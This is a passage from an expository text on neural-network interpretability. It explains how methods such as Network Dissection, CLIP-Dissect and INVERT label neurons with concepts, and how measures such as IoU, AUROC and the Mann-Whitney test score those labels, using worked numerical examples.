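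Broader concepts come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Bykov and colleagues extract 473 superclasses from it and assign each one all the images from the classes below it. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, so "dog" gets 5,900 images, or 11.8% of the validation set, without any new annotation. The superclass also inherits every labelling error from the classes below. WordNet groups things by kind, so "dog" includes huskies but not wolves, whereas a network may group the two together because they look alike.

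A model can also supply the labels. Yan and colleagues mention SigLIP, which was built to match images with text and can estimate, for almost any phrase, the probability that an image matches it. This takes little effort, but the labels contain the model's mistakes. Bykov and colleagues object that such a method explains one network using another that is itself hard to explain. Mistakes that the two networks share are the most troublesome. If both treat a hospital's markings as a sign of lung opacity, the label "lung opacity" will score well on a neuron that detects the markings.

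Ji and colleagues turn the phrase into a set of inputs by prompting an image generator with it, so the set is whatever the generator produces. If a prompt for dogs produces mostly front views of dogs on lawns, the resulting score applies to front views of dogs on lawns. The generator also supplies only images that show the concept, so images that don't show it have to come from another source.

A low rate of labelling errors can greatly reduce a neuron's IoU when the concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a pangolin and a neuron fires on exactly those 10. If the labeller wrongly adds 1% of the other 990, the labelled set grows to about 20 photographs and the neuron's IoU falls from 1.00 to about 0.50. At the same error rate, a perfect detector for the 100 dog photographs would lose much less, because 9 wrong labels would lower its IoU to 100 / 109, or 0.92.

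### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was the first large project of this kind. It merged five existing collections of annotated images into one dataset, Broden, which covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels come with a mask showing which pixels belong to the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

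Merging the sources involved deciding what counts as a concept. Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, dropped 29 overly general synonyms (such as "machine" for "car"), required at least 10 example images per concept and ignored positions such as "left" and "top". A black pixel that one source labelled "left front cat leg" therefore belongs to "cat", "leg" and "black". The closest available label for a channel that responds only to left legs is "leg".

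The method treats each channel of a convolutional network as an attempt to outline every concept in Broden:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's map of activations for each one.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels at or above the threshold.
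4. For each concept, add up the pixels in the intersection of the marked area and the concept's mask over all the images, do the same for the union, and divide. The sums include only images that have at least one label from the concept's category, because not every image has, for example, texture labels.
5. Call the channel a detector for the concept if this IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, keep the best.

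A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because the channel marks only about 0.5% of the pixels by design. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, the IoU can't exceed 0.10 even if every marked pixel is correct. If it covers more than about 12.5%, as a common colour might, the channel can't reach 0.04. On their project's web page, Bau and colleagues show a "dog" channel in a ResNet with an IoU of 0.216 and a "train" channel with 0.293.

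To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches for each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognize places. They kept only channels where the raters agreed with a description people had written in earlier work. In the last convolutional layer, this left 194 of 256 channels. Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% of them, and a second group accepted the human description for 91%. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to a shortage of suitable colours and textures in Broden. Since the patches were the most strongly activating ones, this test, like other ratings of top images, doesn't cover weaker activations.

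Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are special by replacing the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. This rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, however, annotators saw a pattern in most of the top-activating sets for random directions. The two studies used very different networks, but the difference in method may also explain part of the contrast. People who are free to invent a description can find one for almost anything, while a random direction has far fewer chances to match a fixed list of sets.

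The fixed list of concepts is also the main weakness. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel matching a concept people understand can still score badly if Broden lacks that concept. In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe needing a comprehensive set of concepts with labelled images as a strong assumption that is hard to satisfy.

### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses no concept labels. It relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into a vector I and a text into a vector T, and the inner product I · T is large when the text fits the image. Any images can be used, and any list of words can serve as the concepts. The default list is the 20,000 most common English words.

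For N images and M words, the method computes an N × M table P, where P(i, j) is the inner product of the embeddings of image i and word j. Each column is a graded version of c because it measures how well one word fits each image. The method also records the neuron's activation on each image, averaged over positions, and labels the neuron with the word whose column best matches these activations.

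Their preferred measure of the match first collects a set B of images that strongly activate the neuron. For each word t, it computes

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

The first term is high if, according to CLIP, t fits all the images in B. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes words that fit the top images of many other neurons equally well. The final version gives each image a probability of belonging to B instead of fixing the set. This probability falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero after that. The label therefore depends on 100 images, which is 0.2% of the ImageNet validation set. CLIP-Dissect doesn't use human labels, but it still relies on top inputs.

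Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on neurons whose correct labels are known. Each of the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier stands for one class, so its correct label is the class name. With the class names as candidates, CLIP-Dissect chose the right one for 95% of the output neurons in ResNet-50. On a classifier for places, using Broden's images and concepts, it got 58% right and Network Dissection got 44%, even though only Network Dissection had access to Broden's labels. Neurons inside the network have no known correct label. In an evaluation of 500 of them chosen at random, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for about 65%.

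Most surprisingly, CLIP-Dissect labeled some dog and bird neurons correctly using only the CIFAR-100 training set, a collection of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds. It found the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of the 59 bird neurons, and it identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This would be impossible if concepts were sets, because the set of herons in CIFAR-100 is empty and every neuron has an IoU of zero with it. A graded c also carries information about images outside the set, for instance that one dinosaur looks more like a heron than another does. But CLIP-Dissect mislabeled 72 of the 118 dog neurons, and for a neuron inside the network we would have no class name to check the label against.

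The method works only in domains where CLIP works, so Oikarinen and Weng expect it to have trouble with specialized material such as astronomical images. They also note that some neurons do different things at different levels of activation, which a single word can't describe.

### Different concepts with the same members

Network Dissection labelled one channel in AlexNet "crosswalk", while a person had labelled it "horizontal lines". It labelled another "chequered", while the person labelled it "windows". The concepts in each pair are different, but many images show both. In the extreme case, two different concepts apply to exactly the same images.

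Philosophers call the set of things to which a term applies its extension. In an example from W. V. Quine, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may have the same extension, but they don't mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues recognize that philosophers have long disagreed about treating a concept as its extension, since on a Platonic view a concept exists independently of its instances. They choose extensions because researchers infer and check neuron labels from examples anyway.

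Every score for a neuron label on a probing dataset depends only on the pairs (f(xᵢ), c(xᵢ)). Two concepts that have the same value on every input in the dataset therefore get the same score from every similarity measure.

New inputs can help separate two concepts if the concepts differ somewhere outside the dataset. For example, an input showing a man who isn't a doctor separates "male" from "doctor". Quine's example of "has a heart" and "has kidneys" is harder to test with photographs, because all known animals with hearts may have kidneys and neither organ is visible. It is easy to test with a language model, because we can write a sentence about an imaginary creature with a heart and no kidneys. No new input can separate "triangle with three equal sides" from "triangle with three equal angles", since every possible drawing shows both or neither. The set definition therefore treats these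 as one concept with two descriptions. If the difference matters, evidence about which one the neuron represents would have to come from something other than its responses to drawings.

Baker and colleagues give the example of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, the cell represents all three.

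Some pictures distinguish these candidates. A stripe painted on a wall produces an edge without a boundary between objects, and a grey cat on a grey sofa has a boundary but hardly any edge. But a photograph of a painted stripe could have exactly the same pixels as a photograph of two objects side by side. In that case, "boundary between objects" is not a function of the image, because the same image would have to be assigned both 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues' definition handles this case better because c can be the probability that an image like this one shows a real boundary.

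An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much a wider range of inputs can change the verdict. They examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on 168,964 tokens, using simple concepts with sharp boundaries, such as "begins with b". For each letter, they took the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Across all letters and autoencoders, only 5% of these features roughly matched the letter's set. Most were too broad. The feature for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the features tended to include tokens with the letter in second place. A rule describing the region for b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. Zhang and colleagues think the autoencoder had learned something close to "the letter near the start", and the held-out tokens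 were too similar to the original ones to reveal the difference.

Testing with new inputs is also limited, because somebody has to think of a rival concept before they can look for an input that separates it from the label. There are always more rivals, so passing such tests shows only that the label fits better than the alternatives people tried.

### Concepts without sharp boundaries

A set either contains an input or doesn't, but many ordinary concepts have no clear boundary. Broden gives each pixel exactly one of eleven colour names, so a turquoise pixel has to be labelled blue or green. It is also unclear which animals count as "fluffy".

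Suppose a neuron is active on 50 photographs. The dataset contains 40 photographs of clearly fluffy animals and 30 borderline cases. The neuron fires on 38 of the clear cases, 4 of the borderline ones and 8 photographs that show nothing fluffy. If we leave the borderline cases out of the set for "fluffy", the label's IoU is 38 / 52, or 0.73. If we include them in the set, it is 42 / 78, or 0.54. A rival label with an IoU of 0.60 would therefore beat "fluffy" only if we include the borderline cases.

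A graded value of 0.5 can mean that the labeller can't tell whether a blurred animal is a dog, or that the labeller sees clearly that the animal is half wolf. Yan and colleagues define c as a probability, which fits the blurred photograph. They don't present it as a theory of vagueness, and a probability of being a dog assumes that the animal either is or isn't a dog. We could instead read c as a degree of membership and use the same formulas, but IoU, precision and recall in their usual form would still require a cut-off, which brings back the sharp boundary. A more cautious approach is to compute the score under several reasonable boundaries and accept a label only if it scores better than the alternatives under all of them.

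### Concepts without a name

Defining a concept as a set also allows far more concepts than English has words for. A dataset of 1,000 photographs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits. Bau and colleagues found a channel in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. The images that activate it form a set, but English has no common word for that set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. In a language with a word for smooth, pale, rounded bodies, this channel might have only one meaning.

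A labelling method always returns the best candidate on its list, even if none of them fits, so the choice of list matters. Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar CLIP-Dissect's labels for the output neurons of ResNet-50 were to the true class names, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the same images each time, the average similarity was 0.42 when the list was Broden's concepts, 0.53 when it was the 20,000 common words and 0.97 when it was the class names. If a neuron's concept has no name, the list can't include the correct one.

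*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this is the normal situation. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their examples is the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players. They suspect that the move followed a general pattern that nobody has yet identified. Their better evidence comes from chess, where Schut and colleagues developed a way to find concepts in the program AlphaZero that go beyond human play, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

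Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts, even where an existing word seems to fit. The "sentiment neuron" correlates reasonably well with sentiment in a standard dataset, but they would call its concept sentiment_M, with an M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They accept that a longer description in ordinary words may always be possible, but think it would be too cumbersome for regular use, like having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one.

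A long description works as well as a new word for testing a neuron label, provided that people can apply it to new inputs. This condition excludes the label "the inputs that activate this neuron". If any set counts as a concept, that label matches every neuron with an IoU of 1.00, but nobody can use it to predict a new activation without running the network. The chess concepts meet the condition because the grandmasters could learn them. Researchers could similarly test a neuron concept that has no name by showing people some inputs that activate the neuron and some that don't, then asking them to sort new inputs.

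## Area under the ROC curve as a measure of match

We need a number for how well a concept's set of inputs matches a unit's activations, whether or not the concept has a name. IoU and F1 require choosing a threshold first, while the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) uses every possible threshold. AUROC is also the share of pairs, each with one input from the concept's set and one from outside it, in which the unit activates more strongly on the input from the set. This definition is easier to interpret and leads to a significance test.

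### Sweeping the threshold

Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on three pictures of dogs, and 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on five pictures of other things. We start with a threshold above 0.9, where no picture counts as active, and lower it until all of them do. At each step we note the true positive rate (or recall), which is the share of dog pictures above the threshold, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other pictures above it.

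| Threshold just below | Picture added | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | dog | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | other | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.7 | dog | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.4 | dog | 1 | 1/5 |
| 0.3 | other | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0.2 | other | 1 | 3/5 |
| 0.1 | other | 1 | 4/5 |
| 0.05 | other | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal). Each dog picture moves the curve up by 1/3, and each non-dog picture moves it right by 1/5. The area under the curve is made up of five columns, each 1/5 wide. The first is 1/3 high and the other four are 1 high, so the area is 1/15 + 12/15 = 13/15, or about 0.87.

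If a neuron ranks every dog above everything else, the curve goes straight up before it moves right, and the area is 1. If the neuron's activations are unrelated to dogs, the curve stays near the diagonal and the area is about 0.5.

### Counting pairs

Bykov and colleagues define the same quantity without a curve. With n₁ inputs that show the concept and n₀ that don't, they take every pair (x, y) with c(x) = 0 and c(y) = 1, and compute

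AUROC(f, c) = (number of pairs with f(x) < f(y)) / (n₀ × n₁)

The example has 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. The dog picture at 0.9 has a higher activation than all five non-dog pictures. The dog pictures at 0.7 and 0.4 each have a higher activation than four of the non-dog pictures and a lower activation than the one at 0.8. So 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 pairs are correctly ordered, which again gives 13/15.

The two calculations always agree if there are no ties, because each column under the curve belongs to one picture without a dog. The column is 1/n₀ wide, and its height is the share of dog pictures with higher activations than that picture, since those were already above the threshold when the picture was added. The total area is therefore the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by n₀ × n₁. An AUROC of 0.87 means a random dog picture activates the neuron more than a random picture without a dog 87% of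 the time.

### What a ranking leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the activations. If we multiply them all by ten, or replace 0.9 with 900, the AUROC stays at 13/15. This lets us compare units whose activations have very different ranges, but it also means that a neuron that responds much more strongly to dogs than to other inputs may score no better than one that responds only slightly more strongly.

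AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the concept is. If we add 99 copies of each picture without a dog, the share of correctly ordered pairs remains 13/15. But at a threshold just below 0.4, precision falls from 3/4 to 3/103, because there are now 100 false alarms instead of one. A neuron can therefore have a high AUROC and still produce many false alarms when the concept is rare.

The formula above counts a pair only if the dog picture has the strictly higher activation, so a tie counts as a mistake. Ties are common for ReLU neurons and SAE features, which output exactly zero on many inputs. A dead neuron, which always outputs zero, would score 0, as if it had put every pair in the wrong order. The usual solution is to give half credit for ties, which Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, writes as P(X < Y) + ½P(X = Y), where X and Y are the scores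 of random members of the two groups. The dead neuron then scores 0.5. The choice can matter a lot for sparse units. An SAE feature active on 60% of dog pictures and on nothing else scores 0.60 without half credit and 0.80 with it.

With half credit for ties, we can compute AUROC from a two-by-two table by treating the unit as on or off. AUROC is then the average of the recall and the share of inputs without the concept that leave the unit inactive. For the 1,000 photographs, the recall is 30/100 and the second share is 880/900, so AUROC is 0.64. These 880 photographs affect AUROC but not precision, recall, F1 or IoU.

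A neuron can also signal a concept through low activations. If dogs always produce the lowest activations, the AUROC for "dog" is 0, although the neuron perfectly separates dogs from other images. We can flip the score to 1 − AUROC, or use 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation in either direction. We can also allow the label "not dog". INVERT (short for Inverse Recognition), the labelling method that Bykov and colleagues built on AUROC, includes such negations, but by default it allows only concepts that cover at most half of the dataset. "Not dog" covers 88.2% of the ImageNet validation set, so INVERT would have to give this neuron another label.

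### From radar to brain cells

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". Engineers developed the curve during the Second World War to describe how well people could detect enemy objects by radar. An operator who reports every faint blip misses few aircraft but raises many false alarms, while a cautious operator does the opposite. Their results differ even if both can tell aircraft from noise equally well. The curve separates this ability from the operator's willingness to report a blip.

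Psychologists soon used the same idea to study perception. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* describes a judge who tastes two similar foods and has to say which is slightly more rancid. The answers depend partly on how much rancidity the judge needs to notice before reporting it. Signal detection theory therefore counts hits and false alarms separately, instead of just counting correct answers.

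Neuroscientists replaced the judge's answers with the firing of a single cell. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, compared monkeys with single neurons in their cortex at detecting the direction of weak motion in a random display. A cell is easier to study than a judge in that researchers can apply every threshold to its recorded responses afterwards. AUROC gives the accuracy of an ideal observer who sees the cell's response on two trials, one of each kind, and has to say which is which.

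*A neural mechanism for detecting object motion during self-motion* uses AUROC in two ways. The first sorts a neuron's responses by whether an object was moving or stationary. A value above 0.5 means the neuron prefers moving objects, and below 0.5, stationary ones. The second sorts responses on ambiguous trials by the animal's decision, which shows whether the neuron's firing correlates with the decision when the stimulus doesn't determine it. We could do the same for a dog neuron by taking equally ambiguous pictures and sorting its activations by whether the classifier answered "dog". The result would be more relevant to whether the classifier uses the neuron than an ordinary label score is, but it would still be a correlation.

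Ghaderi, Crochet and Petersen (2026), in *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making*, recorded 10,294 neurons in five areas of the mouse cortex and used ROC analysis to count the neurons that fired more than at baseline and, separately, those that fired less. When this many neurons are tested, some will appear selective by chance, so *Dynamics of mesoscale brain network during visual discrimination learning* compares each neuron's 2 × |AUROC − 0.5| with values from randomly shuffled data. A neuron counts as selective only if its value exceeds 95% of the shuffled values in at least 95% of 500 resampled versions of the data.

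### The Mann–Whitney test

Shuffling can show what chance alone would produce, but the Mann–Whitney test often makes it unnecessary. The test's statistic U is the number of correctly ordered pairs, so AUROC is U / (n₀ × n₁). *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits Hanley and McNeil with showing this in 1982.

We can work out the test by hand for the eight pictures. There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight ranks belong to dogs. If the neuron's activations have nothing to do with dogs, all 56 are equally likely. Four of them give 13 or more correct pairs, so the probability of doing this well by chance is 4/56, or about 7%. With so few pictures, an AUROC of 0.87 is not significant at the 5% level.

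With a large dataset, the opposite problem appears. Under pure chance, AUROC roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and, as *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) states, variance

(n₀ + n₁ + 1) / (12 × n₀ × n₁)

An ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so the variance is 50,001 / (12 × 49,950 × 50) and the standard deviation is about 0.041. At the 5% level, an AUROC must reach about 0.567 to be significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for higher activations, and about 0.580 in a two-sided test. For "dog", which has 5,900 images, the standard deviation is only 0.004, and an AUROC of 0.51 is significant in either test.

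Yet an AUROC of 0.58 is a weak match. If the activations of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the two averages are only 0.29 standard deviations apart, and the 500 images with the highest activations would include about one of the 50 that show the concept. A small p-value is evidence that the activations are related to the concept, but the AUROC measures how strong the relationship is. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* points out that even a high AUROC measures only how much the two groups differ. It doesn't favour any particular explanation of the difference.

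Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, show that a label can pass a simple count of hits but fail the Mann–Whitney test. They labelled the 64 neurons in one layer of an image classifier and collected up to 100 Google images for each label. They accepted the 32 labels for which at least 80% of a first batch of images activated the neuron. They then ran the Mann–Whitney test on the remaining images, comparing each label's own images with those for other labels. Twenty-nine labels passed, and the test found no significant difference for the other three, which were for neurons 28 ("cars"), 40 ("plant") and 50 ("field").

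Neuron 28 was active on 97.5% of the car images in the first batch, one of the highest rates, but in the second batch it was also active on 73% of the images obtained using other labels. Assuming 20 car images in that batch, the reported test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. The neuron may still respond slightly more to cars, since 20 images are too few to rule that out. A neuron can also pass the test with a modest AUROC. Neuron 41 ("pole, handrail") passed with a p-value of 0.027, and the same conversion gives an AUROC of only about 0.64.

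Grendár argues that the Mann–Whitney test tests whether AUROC is 0.5, not whether two groups have the same distribution, as textbooks usually say. In each of 10,000 simulations, Grendár drew two samples of 1,000 numbers from bell curves with the same centre but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The average AUROC was 0.50, even though the distributions were very different. The neuron that outputs 2 for dogs and either 0 or 4 for everything else also has an AUROC of 0.5, although its outputs for dogs and non-dogs have different distributions.

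The usual formula also underestimates the variance in this situation. For samples of this size, it gives a standard deviation of 0.013, while the simulated values had a standard deviation of 0.016. A two-sided test based on the formula would give a significant result about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Grendár provides confidence intervals that don't assume equal distributions. An interval is also more informative than a p-value. For an AUROC of 0.58 with 50 positive images, it would run from roughly 0.50 to 0.66.

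### INVERT and Network Dissection

Bykov and colleagues use the test to screen out poor labels. For neuron 592 in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005. However, INVERT chooses the best of 1,473 concepts before it runs the test, and the best of so many will often look significant by chance.

A stronger check uses output neurons, whose correct labels we know. Bykov and colleagues ran INVERT and Network Dissection on the output neurons of five models and counted how often each method found the right class.

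| Model | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | segmentation | 95.06% | 98.77% |
| FCN ResNet50 | segmentation | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| ResNet18 | classification | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet | classification | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 | classification | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The differences on the classifiers are very large, but the comparison is unfair to Network Dissection, which needs a map of activations. A classifier's output neuron produces one number for the whole image, so the method can only mark the entire image or none of it. The masks were also crude, because Bykov and colleagues made them from ImageNet's bounding boxes.

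The threshold probably made the problem worse. The test used 20,000 images, about 20 per class, and Network Dissection's standard threshold marks the top 0.5% of activations, or 100 images. Even if these include all 20 pictures of the correct class, the other 80 show other classes. Suppose the output neuron for "tennis ball" marks all 20 tennis ball pictures, and the ball's box fills 5% of each. The intersection has the area of one full image, so the IoU is 1/100, or 0.01. Suppose 10 of the 20 "racket" pictures are also among the 100, and the racket's box fills 40% of each racket picture. The larger boxes give "racket" an IoU of 4/104, or about 0.04, so it becomes the neuron's label.

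Five classes would fill the 100 images exactly. If the choice among them depended largely on box size, Network Dissection would be correct about one time in five, which is close to its result on all three classifiers. This explanation is only an inference from the settings, but it fits the results better than a general failure of IoU, under which the better classifiers should have been easier to label.

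The segmentation models are a fairer test, because their outputs are maps and the datasets have proper masks. The methods tied on one model, and INVERT led by about three classes on the other. But INVERT needed only labels for whole images, which take much less work to make than masks, and it used the maximum of each map as the activation. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the table alone would. With these simpler labels, INVERT does about as well as Network Dissection on the kind of unit Network Dissection was made for, and it also works on units without maps.

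INVERT still mislabelled 131 of DenseNet161's 1,000 output neurons. A concept's AUROC is the average, over the pictures that show it, of the share of other pictures that each one ranks above. If the "husky" neuron ranks 19 of 20 husky pictures above everything else and one atypical picture in the middle, "husky" scores 0.975. If every malamute picture ranks just below the 19 huskies, "malamute" scores about 0.999 and the neuron gets that label instead. When many related classes score close to 1, a single atypical picture can decide the label.

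Inside a network there is no correct answer to compare with, and each method does better by its own measure. In the third layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognize places, Network Dissection's labels had an average IoU of 0.012 and an average AUROC of 0.55. INVERT's labels had an average AUROC of 0.88, but an average IoU of only 0.0007. For neuron 205 in that layer, Network Dissection's label was "car" and INVERT's was "ocean", which had an IoU of zero. Bykov and colleagues prefer "ocean" because ocean scenes are among the images that activate the neuron most. That is a reasonable argument about whole images, but they rank the images by average activation, as INVERT does.

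AUROC has one clear advantage over IoU in that its chance level is always 0.5. When Bykov and colleagues assigned randomly chosen wrong labels to the outputs of an object detector, the average AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.96 for the correct labels. The chance level of IoU varies with how many pixels the unit and the concept cover.

### Signed scores in protein language models

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) apply AUROC to neurons in two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn to fill in missing ones. To learn how the models recognize a segment that occurs twice in a protein, they labelled the neurons that matter most for this task. Each input is a single token, representing one amino acid in its context. The concepts include the 20 amino acids, more than 100 groups of similar ones, and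 "inside a repeated segment".

These neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones, so the researchers use a signed score. If most tokens that belong to the concept have positive activations, the score is AUROC. If most have negative activations, it is 1 − AUROC. Replacing every AUROC below 0.5 with 1 − AUROC would give different results. Suppose a neuron is positive on every token but lowest on the amino acid proline, with an AUROC of 0.1. That replacement would give 0.9, but the signed score stays at 0.1 because the neuron's activations on proline are positive. The signed score finds concepts that push a neuron towards either end of its range, but unlike ordinary AUROC, it depends on where zero is.

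Each neuron is assigned the concept with the highest score. As a baseline, Pomerants and colleagues replace every concept with a random set of the same number of tokens and record the neuron's highest score again. This is a better comparison than 0.5, because the highest of more than 100 chance scores will usually exceed 0.5. Almost all the neurons score far above the baseline. One neuron in ESM-3 has an AUROC of 0.997 for proline and glycine, two amino acids that disrupt the spiral shape called a helix. A neuron in ESM-C reaches 0.92 for repeated segments.

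Scoring above the baseline rules out noise, but even a weak match can do so. For a concept with 10,000 tokens in a much larger dataset, the standard deviation under chance is only about 0.003. A neuron that responds equally to the amino acids isoleucine and valine would score far above chance for isoleucine alone, although that label covers only half of what it responds to. Pomerants and colleagues also found that the score needed to indicate a good match varies by concept. Their later analyses include neurons that score at least 0.75, but they require 0.99 for special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of a protein, because neurons with lower scores did not reliably show the expected pattern.

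### Writing out a complete claim

A label such as "dog detector" leaves out most of the information needed to test it. One experiment by Bykov and colleagues gives almost all the information a complete claim needs. Some ImageNet photographs have Chinese watermarks, and earlier studies had shown that classifiers can learn to rely on them. With the original concepts, INVERT labelled neuron 154 of a ResNet18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then took 100 ImageNet pictures and put random Chinese text on half of them and random Latin text on the other half. When they added both groups as concepts, the label changed to "Chinese text".

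| Part of the claim | Neuron 154 |
|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron 154 in the average-pooling layer of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet |
| Concept | The 50 pictures with added Chinese text |
| Rival concepts | 1,000 ImageNet classes, 473 superclasses and "Latin text" |
| Inputs | 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the 100 pictures with added text |
| Measure | AUROC |
| Value | 0.99 |
| Chance level | 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.041 |

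The value is twelve standard deviations above chance, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But new pictures could still refute the claim. We could test it by putting different Chinese text on different photographs, after deciding that an AUROC below, say, 0.95 would count as a failure. A result near 0.5 would mean that the neuron had responded to something specific to the first 50 pictures.

A different concept, most obviously "text in any script", could also replace the label "Chinese text". Only 50 of the 50,050 pictures without Chinese text contain Latin text, so if the neuron responded just as strongly to Latin text as to Chinese text, its AUROC for "Chinese text" would fall by only 0.0005. We therefore need to compare the 50 pictures with Chinese text directly with the 50 with Latin text. By chance alone, the AUROC for this comparison would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation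 of 0.058, so a value above about 0.61 would be evidence that the neuron responds more strongly to Chinese text. A value close to 0.5 would favour the broader label.

The claim covers computer-generated text on ImageNet pictures. If the neuron failed to respond to real watermarks on photographs from the web, the numbers would still be correct, but "Chinese watermark detector" would be the wrong summary. A single picture of a chameleon that strongly activates the neuron would not refute the claim, because an AUROC of 0.99 allows for one wrongly ordered pair in a hundred. The claim would also hold if ablating the neuron had no effect on the classifier. Bykov and colleagues found that neuron 154 has one of the three largest weights into the output for "carton", which suggests that the classifier uses it, but that is a separate claim and needs its own test.

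## Which similarity measures can tell right concepts from wrong ones

An AUROC of 0.99 supports the label "Chinese text" only if a wrong label would have scored lower, which depends on the similarity measure as well as the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by taking labels they believed to be right, deliberately making them too broad or too narrow, and checking whether the scores fell. AUROC reliably fell when labels were too broad, but often barely changed when they were too narrow. Correlation, F1 and IoU generally fell in both cases.

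### Two lists of numbers

Oikarinen and colleagues first wrote the evaluations from 19 earlier studies in a common form so that they could compare the measures. For a probing dataset of n inputs, the activation vector a lists the unit's activation on each input, and the concept vector c lists the probability that each input shows the concept. A similarity measure takes both vectors and returns a score, s(a, c).

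Evaluations that look very different fit this form. When people judge a neuron's top images, c contains the share of raters who see the concept in each image, and the measure is precision. In Network Dissection, each entry corresponds to a pixel, and the measure is IoU. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave a language model a neuron's label and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. The predictions serve as c, and the measure is correlation. Most of the studies used only one or two measures, usually without explaining why.

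Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names of precision and recall, and they call our AUROC "inverse AUC". We will call their "AUC" reversed AUROC. It uses the concept vector as the score, and its label is whether the unit counts as active.

### Four more measures

The eight pictures from the AUROC example can also illustrate how the other main measures work. The neuron's activations were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on the three dog pictures, and 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on the other five.

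**Mean activation difference (MAD)** is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. Here it is 0.67 − 0.29 = 0.38.

**Correlation**, in its usual (Pearson) form, measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together:

ρ = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

where μ is a list's mean and σ its standard deviation. If c contains only zeros and ones, and a share p of the inputs shows the concept, this simplifies to

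ρ = MAD × √(p(1 − p)) / σₐ

For the eight pictures, ρ is 0.377 × 0.484 / 0.307, or 0.59.

**Cosine similarity** is Σ aᵢcᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖c‖), where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Here it is 0.77. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's mean from its entries.

**AUPRC** is the area under the precision–recall curve. To compute it, we go down the ranking by activation, note the precision at each dog, and take the average, as Yan and colleagues do. The dogs are in first, third and fourth place, so the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and AUPRC is 0.81. A neuron that ranks inputs at random has an AUPRC of about the concept frequency, here 3/8, and an AUROC of about 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "inverse AUPRC" and use "AUPRC" for the version that takes the concept as the score, which we call reversed AUPRC.

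### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The "pet" neuron fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. AUROC compares activations on inputs with and without a concept, so testing "animal" also requires inputs without animals. Suppose we add 994 such photographs, and the neuron doesn't fire on any of them.

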